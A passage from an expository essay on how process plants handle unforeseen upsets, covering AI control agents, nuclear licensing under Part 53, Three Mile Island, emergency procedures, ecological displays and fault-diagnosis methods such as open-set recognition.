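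Initial results were 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa announced these figures in October 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under way, and did not give the baseline or the length of the comparison. The figures measure efficiency in routine control. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that engineers tested the agents on a wide range of simulated disturbances, which is evidence that they were prepared for foreseen upsets. Unlike Yokogawa, the article also claims that the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training, but it reports no test of this at the plant.

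Honeywell has aimed more directly at upsets. In June 2026 it introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform that makes recommendations and automatically takes some decisions. The company demonstrated it at a working Borouge International petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell says the platform is meant to detect and deal with abnormal situations early, so that each operator can take responsibility for more of the plant.

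The evidence from Ruwais is much thinner than that from Yokkaichi. In *Borouge and Honeywell join forces to demonstrate AI-powered autonomous operations*, Bailey reported an earlier announcement that promised the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation. A Honeywell executive said in 2026 that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Yet the same statement describes the Ruwais project as a proof of concept with "potential" for higher efficiency, and says that Borouge will run further demonstrations and assess whether to expand it. Honeywell does not say which faults the system handled, how often it acted without an operator's approval, or how often it was right. The project therefore shows that a major supplier and its customer want to automate the response to upsets, but it does not yet show that the system can handle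 even foreseen ones.

In pilots, Honeywell's Operations Assistant feature predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes before they occurred. This is the only performance figure in the company's announcement. Chevron and TotalEnergies took part in the pilots, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*. Ten minutes' warning could make a real difference in a fast upset. But the average does not show how many alarms the software missed or how many of its warnings were false, and an operator who knows an alarm is coming still has to find out why.

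### Troubleshooting agents on the market

Like Operations Assistant, the troubleshooting system that ControlRooms launched in September 2026 leaves the action to the operator. One of its four agents looks for anomalies by learning how thousands of measurements normally move together. Another suggests solutions based on engineering principles, plant documents and operating procedures. The other two record operators' observations and prepare summaries for the next shift.

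This design comes closer to what unforeseen upsets require than the Yokkaichi model does, because neither the anomaly detector nor the advisory agent needs a list of faults. ControlRooms says its software is live at more than 30 plants and is earning customers tens of millions of dollars. It also cites one customer's projection of $25 million in extra earnings by 2030. These figures don't include the share of upsets in which the advice was correct, or a comparison of crews with and without the software.

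Some companies are planning for fewer people before such evidence exists. Aker BP intends to start production in 2027 from three platforms in the Yggdrasil area of the North Sea and to operate them from a control room on land. Two will normally have nobody on board. Koch, whose company supplies the platforms' control systems, expects AI to advise planners and operators there and calls fully autonomous operation "a long-term vision". Remote control keeps people out of danger, but during an upset there will usually be nobody on those two platforms to notice an odd smell or free a stuck valve.

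### Reactors whose safety needs no operator action

Engineers can also design a plant so that it stays safe even if the crew does nothing. In some reactor designs, the nuclear reaction slows as the fuel heats up, and coolant circulates without pumps. Nobody has to diagnose the fault, so this approach avoids the question of whether people or machines are better at diagnosis.

US regulation now recognises plants of this kind. On 25 March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued Part 53, a licensing framework that NRC (2026) describes as the first new reactor licensing process in decades. It took effect on 29 April, according to the American Nuclear Society. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 is voluntary and that companies can still apply under the older rules.

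The framework uses the term "self-reliant-mitigation facility" for a plant whose safety does not depend on operators. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) sets out the criteria. The plant must meet its safety limits without human action in every event that its designers analyse. Credible human errors must not be able to disable its protective features, and those features must not need manual operation when equipment fails. The analysis must also show that the plant needs no important human action as an additional layer of defence.

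Operators at a self-reliant plant get a lighter form of licence. At other Part 53 plants, each operator must apply to the Commission individually, pass an examination it has approved, pass a requalification examination at least every 24 months, have a medical examination every two years, and renew the licence every six years. At a self-reliant plant, the regulation itself grants a general licence to anyone the plant employs in the position who observes the licence's conditions. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026) still requires the company to train and examine these operators. The company runs the examinations and proposes how often to repeat them, but the Commission must approve the programme.

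Despite these changes, the Commission still leaves unforeseen upsets to human judgment, even where the safety case gives operators nothing essential to do. Part 53 requires enough operators to monitor a fuelled reactor continually, and they must be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are stationed. The company must run a programme to keep them proficient. It must also make engineering expertise available in case they meet "a situation not covered by procedures or training", in the words of the eCFR. In an emergency, these operators may approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if no permitted action that would protect the public is immediately apparent.

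The Commission has proposed going further for microreactors. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let companies design reactors for remote or autonomous operation and adjust staffing rules to suit smaller operator roles. Power Magazine reports that the rule could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet.

The design approach is the strongest answer to Bainbridge where it is available. It does less to maintain production, since a reactor that has shut itself down safely generates no electricity. It would also be hard to apply at many chemical plants. To make a column like the one at First Chemical safe without intervention, for instance, engineers would have to change what it holds or how it is heated. The nuclear criteria also cover only "analysed" events, which excludes any that nobody has thought of.

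### How much four years of routine control can prove

The main objection to this position is that the best results supporting it come from routine control. Four years without trouble at Yokkaichi are good evidence that the model can run that tower on ordinary days, but little evidence that it can handle rare events. If a tower had an unforeseen upset once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be about two in three, so a clean record would be likely even if the model were useless in an upset.

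ENEOS also chose the task because it suited the method. Sakura's team looked for a process with frequent operator actions, useful data and a clear control aim. An unforeseen upset is rare, has no data of its own, and may force a choice between aims, such as protecting a vessel and keeping the unit running. Success with reinforcement learning also doesn't establish much about reasoning models. The Yokkaichi model learned one task in a simulator of one tower, whereas the technical argument for automating unforeseen upsets is about software that can solve problems it was never trained on.

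Supporters can reply that any sensible company automates routine work first, and that what counts as routine keeps changing. Before 2022, controlling the two valves at Yokkaichi took the judgment of experienced people, and the plant's engineers had tried and failed to automate them. There is also little evidence of how well operators handle unforeseen upsets, for the same reason that there is little for machines, and that evidence includes Toledo. Engineers can at least train a machine on thousands of simulated upsets before it has to handle a real one, many more than any crew will see in a career.

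This is a good reply for foreseen upsets. Engineers can simulate them, compare the machine's response with the best available procedure, and keep the trip as a backup, so there is little reason to wait for years of plant experience before automating them. The reply is weaker for unforeseen upsets, because a simulator contains only the faults that someone has programmed. It would also be hard to repeat the staged rollout that won operators' trust. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months of review would have given the Yokkaichi operators about 17,000 recommendations to judge, while an unforeseen upset may produce only one. The nearest substitute is to test reasoning models on simulated faults that nobody has told them about, and to give practised crews the same faults for comparison.

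## Two middle positions: prepared procedures, and displays that help operators reason

Practised operators and automatic systems would both have to work out a response while an unforeseen upset is under way. Some specialists try to reduce that work. Supporters of prepared procedures want engineers to do most of the thinking in advance, so that the crew only has to follow the steps. Supporters of "ecological" displays would leave the thinking to the crew but show them how the plant is physically working, instead of separate readings. Both groups can cite the same accident in support of their approach.

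### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes what followed. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the primary system, the circuit of water that cools the reactor core. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure. It was on top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the circuit's pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

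The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that operators misread a light in the control room. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close a valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak through the open valve went on for more than two hours. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident. The printer that recorded them fell over an hour behind and at one point jammed.

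The water level reading was misleading too. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel, which was always full in normal running, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer. That level was high even though the circuit was losing water, because the falling pressure made water elsewhere in the circuit boil, and the steam pushed liquid up into the pressurizer. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water fell below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated and partly melted. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the injection.

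The crew had not prepared for this failure, but parts of the industry already knew about it. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and the leak stopped after about 20 minutes, when a backup valve was shut. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then wrote in an internal memo that fuel damage would have been possible, "perhaps probable", at full power. Although engineers had done much of the thinking needed to write instructions, neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do. Three Mile Island's procedure for a stuck relief valve did not mention that water would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve.

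### Procedures that do not begin with a diagnosis

Before the accident, nuclear plants generally used event-oriented procedures. The IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) explains how they worked. Analysts listed single events that could start an accident, such as the loss of a pump, and writers produced a procedure for each. In an emergency, the crew decided which event explained the readings and followed its procedure. A crew that chose wrongly would be following instructions written for a different accident, and if two things had failed together, there might be no suitable procedure.

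The newer procedures are based on the idea that a crew can usually decide what to do next without knowing how the plant reached its current condition. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, distinguishes three types. Symptom-oriented procedures link each abnormal reading directly to actions that correct it. Function-oriented procedures group the readings by safety function, such as removing heat from the core, and give ways to restore any function that is failing. State-oriented procedures combine all the functions into an overall plant state and prescribe actions for each state.

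Procedures based on safety functions help with unforeseen upsets. Faults can combine in far too many ways to write a procedure for each combination, but six safety functions, each either satisfied or not, have only 64 combinations, whatever the faults. If restoring one function hardly affects the others, six procedures are enough. A crew can then have a prepared response to "the core is not getting enough cooling" even when nobody has foreseen the cause.

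Many plants kept their event-oriented procedures as well, because these give the best actions when the diagnosis is right. In one country, according to the IAEA, operators followed them while a shift technical advisor monitored the overall state of the plant. If that state deteriorated past set criteria, the advisor ordered the operators to switch to the state-oriented procedures. This protects against a wrong diagnosis because the advisor can judge the plant's condition without accepting the operators' view of what went wrong.

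### Acting correctly without knowing the cause

Suppose that a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island has shut down, the pressure in its primary circuit is falling and the emergency pumps have started. A much simplified branch of a symptom-based procedure, with invented limits, might read:

1. Check that the emergency pumps are delivering water. If they are not, start them.
2. Work out the margin to boiling: the boiling point at the present pressure, minus the temperature of the water leaving the core.
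3. Reduce the injection only if the margin is at least 20°C, the pressure is steady or rising, the steam generators are removing heat, and the pressurizer level is above its minimum. Otherwise leave the pumps running.
4. If the pressure is still falling, close the backup valve on the relief line.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the pressure has dropped to 70 bar, at which water boils at about 286°C, and the water leaving the core is at 284°C. The margin is only 2°C, so the pumps stay on however full the pressurizer looks. This is the right action whether the operators believe the relief valve is shut or suspect a cracked pipe. If the valve is in fact open, step 4 stops the leak.

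A broken steam line would look similar at first. It draws too much heat out of the primary circuit, so the water there cools and shrinks, the pressure falls and the emergency pumps start. But the water is far below its boiling point, so once the level and pressure have recovered, step 3 lets the crew reduce the flow before the pumps overfill the circuit. The same five steps lead to opposite actions in the two accidents, and the crew does not have to identify either one.

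These steps won't find a cracked pipe, however. The injected water comes from a limited supply, so someone eventually has to locate the leak or cool the plant enough to make the leak harmless.

### The argument for discipline

Edward Frederick, an operator at Three Mile Island during the accident, later said that no operator should ever face a situation that had not been "pre-analyzed by an engineer" (Massaiu, 2016, *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*). The Westinghouse owners' group maintains the emergency procedures for most of the world's pressurised-water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island. It says an operator following these procedures "responds to the changing states rather than controlling the plant".

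Engineers have months to write a procedure, so they can calculate what each action would do, try alternatives on a simulator and ask colleagues to look for mistakes, whereas a crew may have only minutes to respond, with a hundred alarms sounding. A written response is also much the same from one crew to the next, so a regulator can examine it beforehand. Some advocates of strict compliance think procedures should cover every contingency and would rewrite a procedure whenever a gap appears. Others accept that the written response will sometimes be slow or second-best, but still prefer it because a crew that invents its own response might damage the core.

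Three Mile Island supports this argument only in part. The operators overrode an automatic system that would have saved the core, but they did so to follow a rule about the pressurizer level, even while other readings pointed to a leak. Following that rule more strictly would not have helped, because the value of following a procedure depends on the quality of the analysis behind it. The newer procedures replaced the rule with a better one, which uses several readings to establish whether water is cooling the core.

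Most of the IAEA's advice to procedure writers is about improving that analysis. The IAEA advises them to record the reason for each choice, so that a later editor does not undo it by accident. It also advises them to use realistic calculations, because the deliberately pessimistic ones that regulators require for a licence can hide useful ways to recover and give a false idea of how much time the crew has. It recommends testing the procedures against multiple failures that go beyond the events on the original list.

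### Conflicts and gaps

Treating each safety function separately works only if restoring one has little effect on the others, which is not the case for some combinations of faults. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes a simulated reactor that had lost its normal means of removing heat and also had a leaking relief valve. Starting emergency injection would make up for the leak but could delay the recovery of heat removal. The only written guidance was a caution that left the choice to the crew if conditions "degraded". In another scenario, one procedure contained relevant guidance, but the permitted transitions between procedures did not always lead to it.

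The IAEA recommends that restoring a threatened safety function take priority over everything else. This rule settles conflicts with less important work, but it doesn't help when two safety functions are in danger and an action that helps one harms the other. Designers can rank the functions in advance, though a fixed ranking may be wrong for a particular combination of faults.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a 1983 report, warned that very different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so guidance based on a few symptoms could lead operators to an unclear diagnosis and an ineffective response.

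On 14 March 1993, a steam generator tube ruptured at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, letting radioactive water from the reactor circuit into the steam side. Under the procedures, the crew was to identify this kind of accident by a radiation alarm. According to Massaiu, the crew reached the relevant step twice when the monitors were not in alarm, and its training had discouraged it from going back to repeat the check. The operators eventually worked out the cause themselves and brought the plant to a safe state by departing from the procedures, as crews in simulators have also had to do. So even a symptom-based procedure can contain a diagnosis, in the form of a branch that depends on one instrument at one moment, and can fail there much as the older procedures did.

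Refineries and chemical plants may have more to gain from prepared procedures than nuclear plants, because many have fewer of them. Missing procedures were a problem at Toledo and in the incidents the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium studied. But nuclear owners can share the cost of analysis among many similar reactors, while most chemical processes are one of a kind. A short general procedure, such as cutting the feed whenever the pressure keeps rising, would cost much less to write, but operators would still have to find the fault before returning to normal running.

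### Displays based on physical balances

In 1992 the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out ecological interface design, a method meant for problems that operators cannot solve by following a rule. The word "ecological" refers to the relationship between people and the environment they work in. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) explains that conventional designers anticipate certain events and work out what information operators need for them. Ecological designers start from an analysis of the plant itself and choose information that should be useful in any event.

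Displays that help operators reason show the plant at several levels. The top level shows the plant's purposes, such as producing electricity safely. Below these are the flows of mass and energy those purposes depend on, then functions such as pumping and cooling, and finally the equipment that carries them out. An operator who sees that a condenser is removing too little heat can follow the links down to the pumps and valves that might be responsible. The operator can also follow the links up from a failed pump to see which functions are at risk.

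Designers also try to show these relationships graphically so that people can see a problem without doing arithmetic. *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time*, a 2025 paper, describes an experimental interface that uses gauges and bars to show the supply of cooling water, the demand for it and the difference between them.

Mass and energy balances are useful in an unforeseen upset because conservation laws hold whatever has failed. For a tank,

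rate of change of contents = inflow − outflow

Suppose the meters show 100 tonnes an hour flowing into a tank and 90 flowing out. The tank should gain 10 tonnes an hour, but after half an hour the level has not risen. The tank may be leaking, one of the flow meters may be wrong, or the level gauge may be stuck. If a feedback loop controls the level, a leak would produce these readings, because the loop would partly close the outlet valve to compensate. Nothing looks wrong on an ordinary screen, because all three readings are plausible and the operator wants a steady level. A balance display would show that 10 tonnes an hour were unaccounted for.

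The operator can then test the possible explanations. If a meter at the next vessel also reads 90, the outflow reading is probably right. If the feed pump's speed is consistent with a flow of 100, the inflow reading is probably right too. A field operator can check the level at the tank. If all three readings are correct, a leak is the most likely remaining explanation. The operator has to make this diagnosis, but the display can help even if its designer did not foresee a leak.

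The instruments limit the method. If each flow meter is accurate to within 2 per cent, the difference between flows of 100 and 90 tonnes an hour is uncertain by two or three tonnes an hour. A leak of 10 tonnes an hour would stand out, but a leak of 2 could go unnoticed. At Three Mile Island, even a well-designed display could not have shown a complete water balance, because no instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel. It could have shown whether the relief valve was actually closed if the valve had been fitted with a position sensor.

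### The Halden experiment

Lau and colleagues tested ecological displays at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, on a full-scale simulator of a working 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, identifies the plant as Forsmark 3 in Sweden. Six licensed crews from the plant took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the researchers analysed only the turbine operators' performance.

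The study compared three sets of screens. The traditional screens reproduced the plant's old wall panels, with readings placed on diagrams of the pipes and equipment. The advanced screens added small trend charts and some other graphics to the diagrams. The ecological screens showed mass and energy flows. All three sets used the same alarm displays. In *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*, Lau and Jamieson describe how ecological design was applied to the condenser, which turns used steam back into water.

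Each crew went through six scenarios, two with each set of screens. The plant's procedures could resolve the disturbance in three of the scenarios but not in the others, so those were unforeseen upsets for the crew. The researchers scored the five to ten minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it, to distinguish noticing a problem from dealing with it. Experts had written an ideal response to each scenario beforehand, and during the run one of them watched the operators and awarded up to three points for each item. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically for how demanding the operators had found the work.

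The ecological displays produced clearly better scores only before the first alarm in unforeseen upsets. The differences between displays were negligible in foreseen upsets, and after the alarm in either kind. A test of whether the effect of the display depended on the type of scenario and the phase gave F = 6.08 and p = 0.02, so a pattern at least this strong would appear about one time in fifty if there were no such dependence. The dependence accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in the scores.

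Noticing an unforeseen problem before any alarm sounds gives the crew more time. The theory also predicted better performance after the alarm, but the results did not show this. Lau and colleagues suggest that even an unforeseen upset involves much routine work once the operators have decided what to do. They also point out that operators controlled valves and pumps the same way with all three sets of screens. A simpler possibility is that seeing what is wrong does not necessarily help someone choose a response.

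The evidence is mixed on whether ecological displays improve awareness, meaning how well operators understand the plant's condition. One analysis from the same project found that they improved awareness over traditional displays, but only in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. Kwok, using three measures of awareness, concluded more cautiously that operators new to ecological displays had awareness comparable to that of operators with traditional ones. Kwok expected awareness to improve with more training and experience.

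Each operator met only one unforeseen upset with each set of displays, so the main finding depends on six scores per set, and one or two unusually alert operators could have changed it. The expert who awarded the points could presumably see which displays the operator was using. On the other hand, the comparison may have been unfair to the new displays, because the operators had about seven hours of training in the experiment but had worked for years at a plant whose panels the traditional displays copied.

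Other studies offer some support. Lau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jamieson with professional operators on a full-scale petrochemical simulator, which agreed with many of the laboratory findings in favour of ecological displays. Anokhin and Ivkin, in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, describe a four-month trial on the simulator of the Leningrad nuclear plant, but it too had only six licensed operators. Anokhin's 2017 review of the field reports that participants in one of the first nuclear studies thought the display would help novices build a mental picture of the plant, but was too crowded for anyone to grasp a situation easily. Such crowding could be a serious drawback during an alarm flood.

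### Combining procedures and displays

Procedures and displays fail in different circumstances, so a plant could reasonably use both. Symptom-based procedures can keep a reactor safe while the cause is unknown, and a balance display can help the crew find it. Lau and colleagues likewise recommend testing ecological displays that include procedural support. Operators would still need to understand the process well enough to interpret a broken balance. Ecological displays may help them maintain that understanding, because they have to draw their own conclusions from the displays every day.

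But a computer can also subtract 90 from 100, and its performance does not decline after half an hour. Software could monitor every balance in the plant and pass any discrepancy to a diagnostic program instead of a person. Whether operators should still make the inference therefore depends partly on how well such programs diagnose faults that are new to them.

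## Why diagnosis learned from past faults fails on new ones

Conventional troubleshooting software detects a change by comparing the plant's readings with normal operation, then identifies the cause by comparing the change with past faults. It often detects a new fault but usually cannot identify its cause.

### Detecting a change

Principal component analysis, a standard method of detecting faults, relies on the tendency of many plant measurements to rise and fall together. The software takes a record of normal operation and standardises each measurement, so that a value of 2 means two standard deviations above average. It then finds the few combinations of measurements, called principal components, that account for most of the variation. These components make up the normal pattern, and the software treats the remaining variation as noise.

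For each new reading, the software calculates two numbers. T² measures how far the reading has moved within the normal pattern. The squared prediction error, or SPE, measures how far it lies from the pattern.

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

SPE = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

Here t is the reading's position along a component, λ is the variance along that component in normal operation, x is a measurement, and x̂ is the value the pattern predicts for it.

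In one example, the flow through a length of pipe and the pressure drop across it have a correlation of 0.9, with each measured in standard deviations from its average. The main component is the direction in which both rise together, t = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. It accounts for 1.9 of the total variance of 2, which leaves 0.1 for differences between the two measurements. If the flow reads 2 and the pressure drop reads −2, neither triggers an alarm set at three standard deviations. The position along the component is (2 − 2)/√2 = 0, so T² is also 0. The component therefore predicts 0 for each measurement, and the SPE is 2² + (−2)² = 8. The average SPE in normal operation is 0.1, so the reading is plainly abnormal.

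The calculation doesn't show what is wrong. Someone may have opened a bypass around the pipe, or either instrument may be faulty. Engineers often use a contribution plot, which shows how much each measurement adds to the error, but here each adds 4. Even when one measurement stands out, it may not be the source of the fault. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution plot for a Tennessee Eastman fault in which the reactor's cooling water arrives at the wrong temperature. The cooling-water flow contributed most. An operator using the plot would look in the right part of the plant, but the flow had presumably changed because the control loop was compensating for the temperature.

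Detectors trained only on normal operation can perform very well on large faults. In *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) fitted the Mahalanobis distance to 302 samples of normal running from a nuclear plant simulator. This measure combines all the deviations from normal into one number and allows for their correlations. At a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the detector flagged all 17 types of simulated accident and 97 per cent of the individual accident samples.

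Smaller faults are harder to detect. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes a test with ten Tennessee Eastman simulators, in which one simulator at a time had a weaker fault than earlier studies had used. Monitoring based on principal components missed every fault. The data may still contain signs of a fault that one method misses. For a fault in the condenser's cooling water, the version of principal component analysis that Ammar Khodja and colleagues used correctly classified only 16 per cent of samples as normal or faulty. A set of simple equations, each predicting one sensor from all the others, classified nearly 100 per cent correctly.

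### A list without "none of these"

To name the fault, a closed-set classifier gives each known fault a score and converts the scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax formula:

probability of a fault = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all known faults)

If a classifier gives three known faults scores of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. The probability of the top fault is 54.6/58.3, or about 94 per cent. The three probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so the classifier reports 94 per cent even if the true fault is none of the three.

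The 94 per cent figure only compares the known faults with each other, so it doesn't measure how well the top-scoring fault fits the readings. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would also give 94 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores.

These classifiers are excellent at identifying known faults. The best one that Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested was a neural network that processes each stretch of data both forwards and backwards in time. It identified the twenty standard Tennessee Eastman faults with 98.76 per cent accuracy, against 91 per cent for a simpler method based on decision trees. This is good evidence for using such software in foreseen upsets, but it doesn't show how the software would perform on a fault it wasn't trained on. If two known faults occur together, a classifier trained on single faults can identify at most one of them. The crew may then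 repair that fault and not know why the plant is still getting worse.

### Teaching a classifier to reject

The most direct remedy is open-set recognition, which lets the classifier label a case "unknown". Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, tested a version called OpenMax on simulated nuclear accidents. OpenMax records the classifier's typical scores for each known accident. For a new case, it estimates how unusual the scores would be for each known accident, from 0 to 1, and moves that fraction of the accident's score to an extra category, "unknown".

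Suppose the scores are again 4, 1 and 0, and w is 0.9 for all three faults because the readings resemble none of them. The scores shrink to 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and "unknown" receives 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5. After the softmax step, "unknown" has a probability of about 96 per cent. If w were 0.1, "unknown" would get only about 4 per cent, and the classifier would still diagnose the first fault.

Kim and colleagues trained three designs of neural network three times each, leaving out a different type of accident each time: a loss of coolant, a ruptured steam generator tube or a broken steam line. Seven of the nine resulting models recognised more than 99 per cent of the unseen accident's samples as unknown. One recognised 89 per cent, and another only 38 per cent, when the steam-line break was the unseen accident. The designs differed only in the mathematical function inside the network, and before the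 researchers added OpenMax, all nine models had perfectly classified the accidents they were trained on. A plant owner therefore could not have identified the weakest model from its performance on known accidents.

The good results for OpenMax are probably also too favourable. Kim and colleagues tested many settings and reported the one with the best average accuracy, which included accuracy on the unseen accident. They acknowledge that the data needed to choose a setting this way are generally unavailable for unexpected events. They suggest treating a known accident as unseen and tuning on that instead, which works only if the actual unexpected accident is about as hard to recognise.

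Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, ran a larger test on the Tennessee Eastman plant. They trained on normal operation and 12 faults and kept three others for testing. On average, six established rejection methods, including OpenMax, misclassified more than half of the unseen-fault samples as known conditions. Their new method misclassified 1.28 per cent.

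The improvement came largely from allowing for different operating modes. The same fault produces different readings at different production rates, so its examples form separate clusters. A single boundary around all of them also encloses the empty space between them, and an unknown fault that falls there is mistaken for the known one. Li and colleagues therefore gave each cluster its own boundary.

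How easily a method rejects a fault also depends on the fault. When the unseen fault was a lost feed, every method had an overall accuracy above 91 per cent. When it was fault 20, one of the undisclosed faults, some established methods fell to about 54 per cent. A lost feed probably looks like nothing in the training data, while fault 20 may resemble several known faults. The new method handled both, but all three unseen faults were single faults from the same simulator as the training data. Li and colleagues also got more than 99 per cent accuracy on a real laboratory rig, but it had only two faults, both blockages.

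Rejecting too readily also causes problems. The new method wrongly labelled 1.12 per cent of samples from known conditions as unknown. At one sample every three minutes, that would be about five false "unknowns" a day, unless the software waited for several in a row. In a foreseen upset, a false rejection also deprives the crew of a correct diagnosis they could have used.

*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (Aseeri, 2026) describes a method that limits how often known accidents are wrongly rejected as unfamiliar. The method scores each accident for unfamiliarity and sets the rejection threshold using known accidents that were left out of training. With 99 such accidents and a target error rate of 5 per cent, the basic rule would put the threshold at the 95th lowest score. If future known accidents come from the same distribution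 as those 99, the chance of wrongly rejecting one is at most 5 per cent. There is no similar guarantee that the method will reject a new kind of accident, because nobody has examples from which to set that limit.

Aseeri tested the method by leaving whole families of nuclear accidents out of training. Ohemeng and Sheldon quote an AUROC of 0.884 for this test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unseen accident gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one, so the method put about one pair in nine in the wrong order. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.820 on the same task, but 0.999 at telling accidents from normal running in Ohemeng and Sheldon's own test, which used data from the same simulator. The comparison is rough because Aseeri applied the distance to a neural network's internal representation, not to the raw readings. Still, detecting an accident is evidently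 much easier than recognising that it is of a new kind.

Correctly labeling a fault "unknown" is useful because the crew then knows not to rely on the classifier, but they still have to find the cause.

### Physical models and causal graphs

Other remedies use knowledge of the plant instead of examples of faults. Model-based diagnosis uses equations for mass, energy and chemical reactions to predict what each instrument should read. The software then examines the residuals, the differences between prediction and measurement. The balance display that would reveal a leaking tank uses the same principle, except that a person interprets the residuals.

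To name a fault, the software can check which residuals have moved away from zero. For the tank, one residual might compare inflow, outflow and level, and another might compare the inflow meter with the speed of the feed pump. A leak disturbs only the first residual, while a faulty inflow meter disturbs both. The software can identify a leak this way without a record of an earlier one. But if the tank leaks and the meter fails at the same time, both residuals move, just as they would for the meter alone, and the software may miss the leak. Engineers can separate more combinations by adding instruments and equations, but this costs money and some combinations still look alike.

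A model also has to be accurate enough that its own errors don't look like faults. Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, calls building a precise physical model "often extremely challenging" when a system is complex and its mechanisms are unclear. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, simulated a laboratory distillation column with a two-litre vessel. After they adjusted the model to a single experiment, it predicted the others well, but the simulations covered only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies in the experimental data. The model could reproduce a wrong setting for heat or pressure, but it had no equations for foaming or corrupted sensor data.

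Detailed models can also be too slow to use during an upset, so engineers train neural networks to approximate them. These networks again depend on past examples. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) reports that, across 1,100 test scenarios, one such network tended to make larger errors on cases further from its training data. The researchers use that distance to decide which cases to run through the full physics program.

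Causal graphs need less precision. An engineer draws an arrow from each part or variable to the ones it affects. When several readings become abnormal, the software follows the arrows backwards to find something that would explain them all. Nobody has to list the faults in advance. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026) argues for a version that links a plant's goals to the functions and equipment they depend on.

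Building these graphs has usually taken experts a lot of manual work. Marandi and colleagues use a language model to draft one from documents about a reactor's emergency cooling system, but say experts must check it because a missing element or a wrong link can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Feedback loops are also a problem. If a temperature affects a valve and the valve affects the temperature, following the arrows backwards can lead in a circle. Some faults also create connections that aren't in the plant's design. For example, a cracked tube in a heat exchanger joins two streams that the design keeps apart, so a graph drawn from the design has no arrow between them.

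### Simulated faults

If the records contain too few faults, engineers can simulate more, including ones that have never occurred at the plant. This is probably the best way to cover upsets that engineers can foresee, but a closed-set classifier still cannot identify a fault that was missing from its training data.

A related method, zero-shot diagnosis, is meant to identify faults from written descriptions when there are no past examples. *S2S-FDD* (2026) credits the idea to Feng. A classifier learns to recognise attributes, such as where a disturbance enters the plant and whether it is sudden or gradual, and these are matched to the description of a fault. In this form, someone must still have thought of the fault and described it, so the method deals with faults that engineers foresaw but never recorded.

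Simulated data are also cleaner than real data. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 30 methods could detect a fault, without having to identify it, on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on three datasets from a small distillation plant in Germany. Methods were scored by F1, which is high only if a method catches most anomalies and raises few false alarms. The average was 0.859 on the simulation and 0.532 on the real plant, where the best result on any of the three datasets was 0.718.

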